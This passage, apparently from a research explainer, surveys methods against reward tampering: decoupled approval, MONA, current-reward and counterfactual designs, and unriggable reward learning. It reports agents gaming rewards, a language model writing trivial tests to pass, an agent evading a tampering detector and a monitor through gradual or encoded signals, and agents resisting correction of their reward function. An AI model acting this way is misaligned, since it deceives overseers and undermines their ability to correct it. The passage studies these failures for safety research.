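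Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption affects all queries equally:

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where s′ is the state that follows a. Tampering can change c(s′) by any amount, but that amount is independent of k because the agent drew a and k separately. The average contribution of the corruption to the update is therefore the average of c(s′) multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. On average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted approval.

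Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and the agent currently tampers half the time. The table compares three cases in which tampering adds 10 points to feedback.

| Feedback | Average for working | Average for tampering | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the action performed | 1 | 10 | Tampering |
| On a separate query, with 10 added to any query | 6 | 5 | Working |
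| On a separate query, with 10 added only to queries about tampering | 1 | 5 | Tampering |

In the second case, tampering inflates both averages by 5, so the difference between them is still the true 1 point. In measurement-error terms, the exposure is now the query. We infer from the definitions that the error is nondifferential across queries within a state, because the amount that tampering adds does not depend on the query. The error is still differential with respect to the action performed, because tampering raises the feedback. Decoupling keeps the arrow from the action to the error, but training no longer compares the actions that this arrow affects.

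The same arithmetic suggests that the method can tolerate some non-additive corruption. If tampering replaced all feedback with a fixed value of 10, the averages would be 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering, so working would still have the higher average, though by a smaller margin. But if one act of tampering fixed the feedback permanently, the agent could learn nothing more from it.

The third case breaks the assumption more dangerously. Uesato and colleagues call actions self-aggrandising if they raise the feedback specifically on queries about themselves. An assistant might do this by persuading its user that flattery is helpful, because the user would then approve of flattery in particular. The error is then differential across queries too. In the example, if the agent tampers with probability x, queries about tampering receive average feedback of 10x, so training favours tampering only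 if x is above 10%. If the feedback were on the action performed, training would favour tampering at any x. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that decoupling can still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they do not prove it.

They tested the method in a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks conveys the value of the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. A small apple is worth 1 point and a large one, behind a locked door, is worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

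| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action performed, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
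| True reward delivered without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate probably reflects accidental contact. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, although the supervisor never penalised tampering.

The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it, but it did much worse against an agent that had. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

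Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise. A neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor, so the experiment assumes accurate approval. Real supervisors would also have to judge actions without seeing their results, because the agent does not perform the actions it submits for approval.

### Agents that do not plan ahead

Much of the improvement in the apple experiment came from using approval feedback, even without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, compared with 78% for standard reinforcement learning. The approval-trained agents did not plan ahead, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they used them when the route to the apples passed nearby.

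MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, relies on this effect. The short-sighted agent in the camera gridworld used this method, maximising its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove from the causal diagrams that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent can have one only on the state, reward and approval at its current step. A MONA agent may still gain by deceiving the overseer about the current action, but not by preparing a trick that would increase its reward later.

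They also tested the method on language models. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times and then a wrong program that passed it. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones, although both agents trained with the same rewards for each step.

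In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average 0.4 points per application. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality by how favourably it described the applicant, and it averaged more than 0.4 points. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

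The protection depends on what the approval is based on. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten applications, the agent again learned to signal nationality. The approval now depended on the effects of the rewrite, which restored a path from the hidden signal to the agent's utility.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original camera experiment with a neural-network agent, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. But the approval in that experiment came from a perfect policy for the task. When Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best run had no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. That run trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and an agent that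 fails at almost everything has little chance to hack. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

MONA removes only an incentive to tamper, and it cannot prevent tampering that takes a single step. It also makes the agent miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The language-model experiments used episodes of only two steps, so they do not show how the method would perform on software tasks that take hours. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and patch reward hacking.

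### Changing what the agent maximises

Everitt and colleagues describe agents that can plan far ahead but whose objective gives them no reason to tamper. Of the four main designs they analyse, three protect the reward function and one protects its input.

An agent can judge all future states by its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_k are the function's parameters at time k. Changing the parameters later cannot raise this sum directly. But an agent that foresees how a new function would change its later actions has a reason to protect the old one, even from correction. In the gridworld with changeable reward parameters, this agent avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and collects rocks. Another version plans as if it would keep following its current function even if the parameters changed.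 It does not avoid the user or tamper with the parameters, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward, which it never observes, and treats feedback as evidence about that reward. Falsifying the evidence would not change the intended reward, so the agent's only motive for influencing the feedback is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, the agent visits the user as soon as possible if it trusts the user's updates. But someone has to tell the agent how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent cannot learn this from the data, for the same reason that the no-free-lunch theorem holds.

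A counterfactual agent uses the reward function that would have arisen if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For example, the safe policy in the gridworld might be to visit the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Changing the actual parameters does not alter what would have happened under the safe policy.

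Belief-based rewards address input tampering by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens can still represent where the real diamonds are, since it needs that information to predict what it will see when the fake comes off.

| Design | Path it removes | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | From an action through a later reward function directly to reward | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent may resist correction or, in the other version, fail to protect the function from accidents |
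| Direct learning | From feedback to reward, except through the agent's own later actions | The agent has a correct model of how feedback arises | A wrong model can make it ignore good corrections |
| Counterfactual reward function | From an action to the function used for scoring | The agent can predict how the user would have responded to the safe policy | It ignores corrections that would not have happened under that policy |
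| Belief-based rewards | From the observation straight to reward | The reward function interprets the beliefs correctly | Retraining the agent's model of the world can change what its beliefs mean to the reward function |

The first three designs also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the feedback or the function's settings. Most versions further assume that the function or feedback carries no information about how the world works. These conditions can fail in practice. For instance, if other agents can read an agent's reward function, that agent may gain by changing the function to look more cooperative.

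Using the current reward function removes only the agent's incentive to cause errors. A faulty function remains faulty until someone corrects it, and the agent could still damage it by accident. Direct learning also leaves errors in the feedback, but the agent can discount them if its model of the feedback is right. Epidemiologists similarly correct measurements using error rates they take as known, and both methods fail if their assumptions about the errors are wrong.

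The other two designs come closer to removing the error itself. A counterfactual agent's actions cannot change the function that scores them, though the user might have made mistakes under the safe policy too. With belief-based rewards, a fake diamond no longer counts as a real one if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the reward function reads them correctly. Direct learning and the counterfactual design can both require heavy computation and may lead an agent to seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating its user.

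Designers can combine belief-based rewards with the version of current-reward optimisation in which the agent does not resist correction. Under the stated assumptions, the agent then has no instrumental goal of reward function tampering or input tampering, although it can still exploit a badly chosen reward function. Everitt and colleagues work through these designs on small gridworld examples and leave practical, scalable versions for later research.

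### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Direct learning and counterfactual rewards both aim to stop an agent from choosing what it learns to want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two versions of this aim. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the reward function and the agent's experience only provides evidence about it:

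P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Here R is a reward function, h is the agent's history of actions and observations, and the sum is over every possible environment μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Achieving the goal is worth 10 if it is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals the answer.

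If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. Each parent says "banker" half the time, so the choice of parent makes no difference on average, but it does decide the child's goal whenever the parents disagree.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

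In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey guessed that unriggability and uninfluenceability correspond to different kinds of zero treatment effect. A reward process would be unriggable if the agent's decision had no average effect on the reward function the agent learns, and uninfluenceable if the decision had no effect in any individual case. If so, uninfluenceability resembles the sharp null hypothesis behind the test under no true effect.

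The comparison is suggestive but inexact. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments has the same average reward function for every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. Some of the uninfluenceable process's reward functions may be strange mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so uninfluenceability does not guarantee that the agent learns what its designers intended.

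Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example on a 12-square board with a penalty of 0.1 per move. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
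| Both would say "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the banker's prize | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then takes the banker's prize | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent can predict that asking would give it the less rewarding goal, so it doesn't ask, stays uncertain, and counts the banker's prize at half its value. In the second row, it can already predict the answer but wastes moves asking anyway, because "banker" becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. Going straight to the prize would have been better under either goal.

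Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual method with a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by doing so. But the designers must then define what would have happened without the agent, and in the parent example they must specify what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so to protect it from the agent, designers must settle many of these details in advance, when they know least about what the agent will do.
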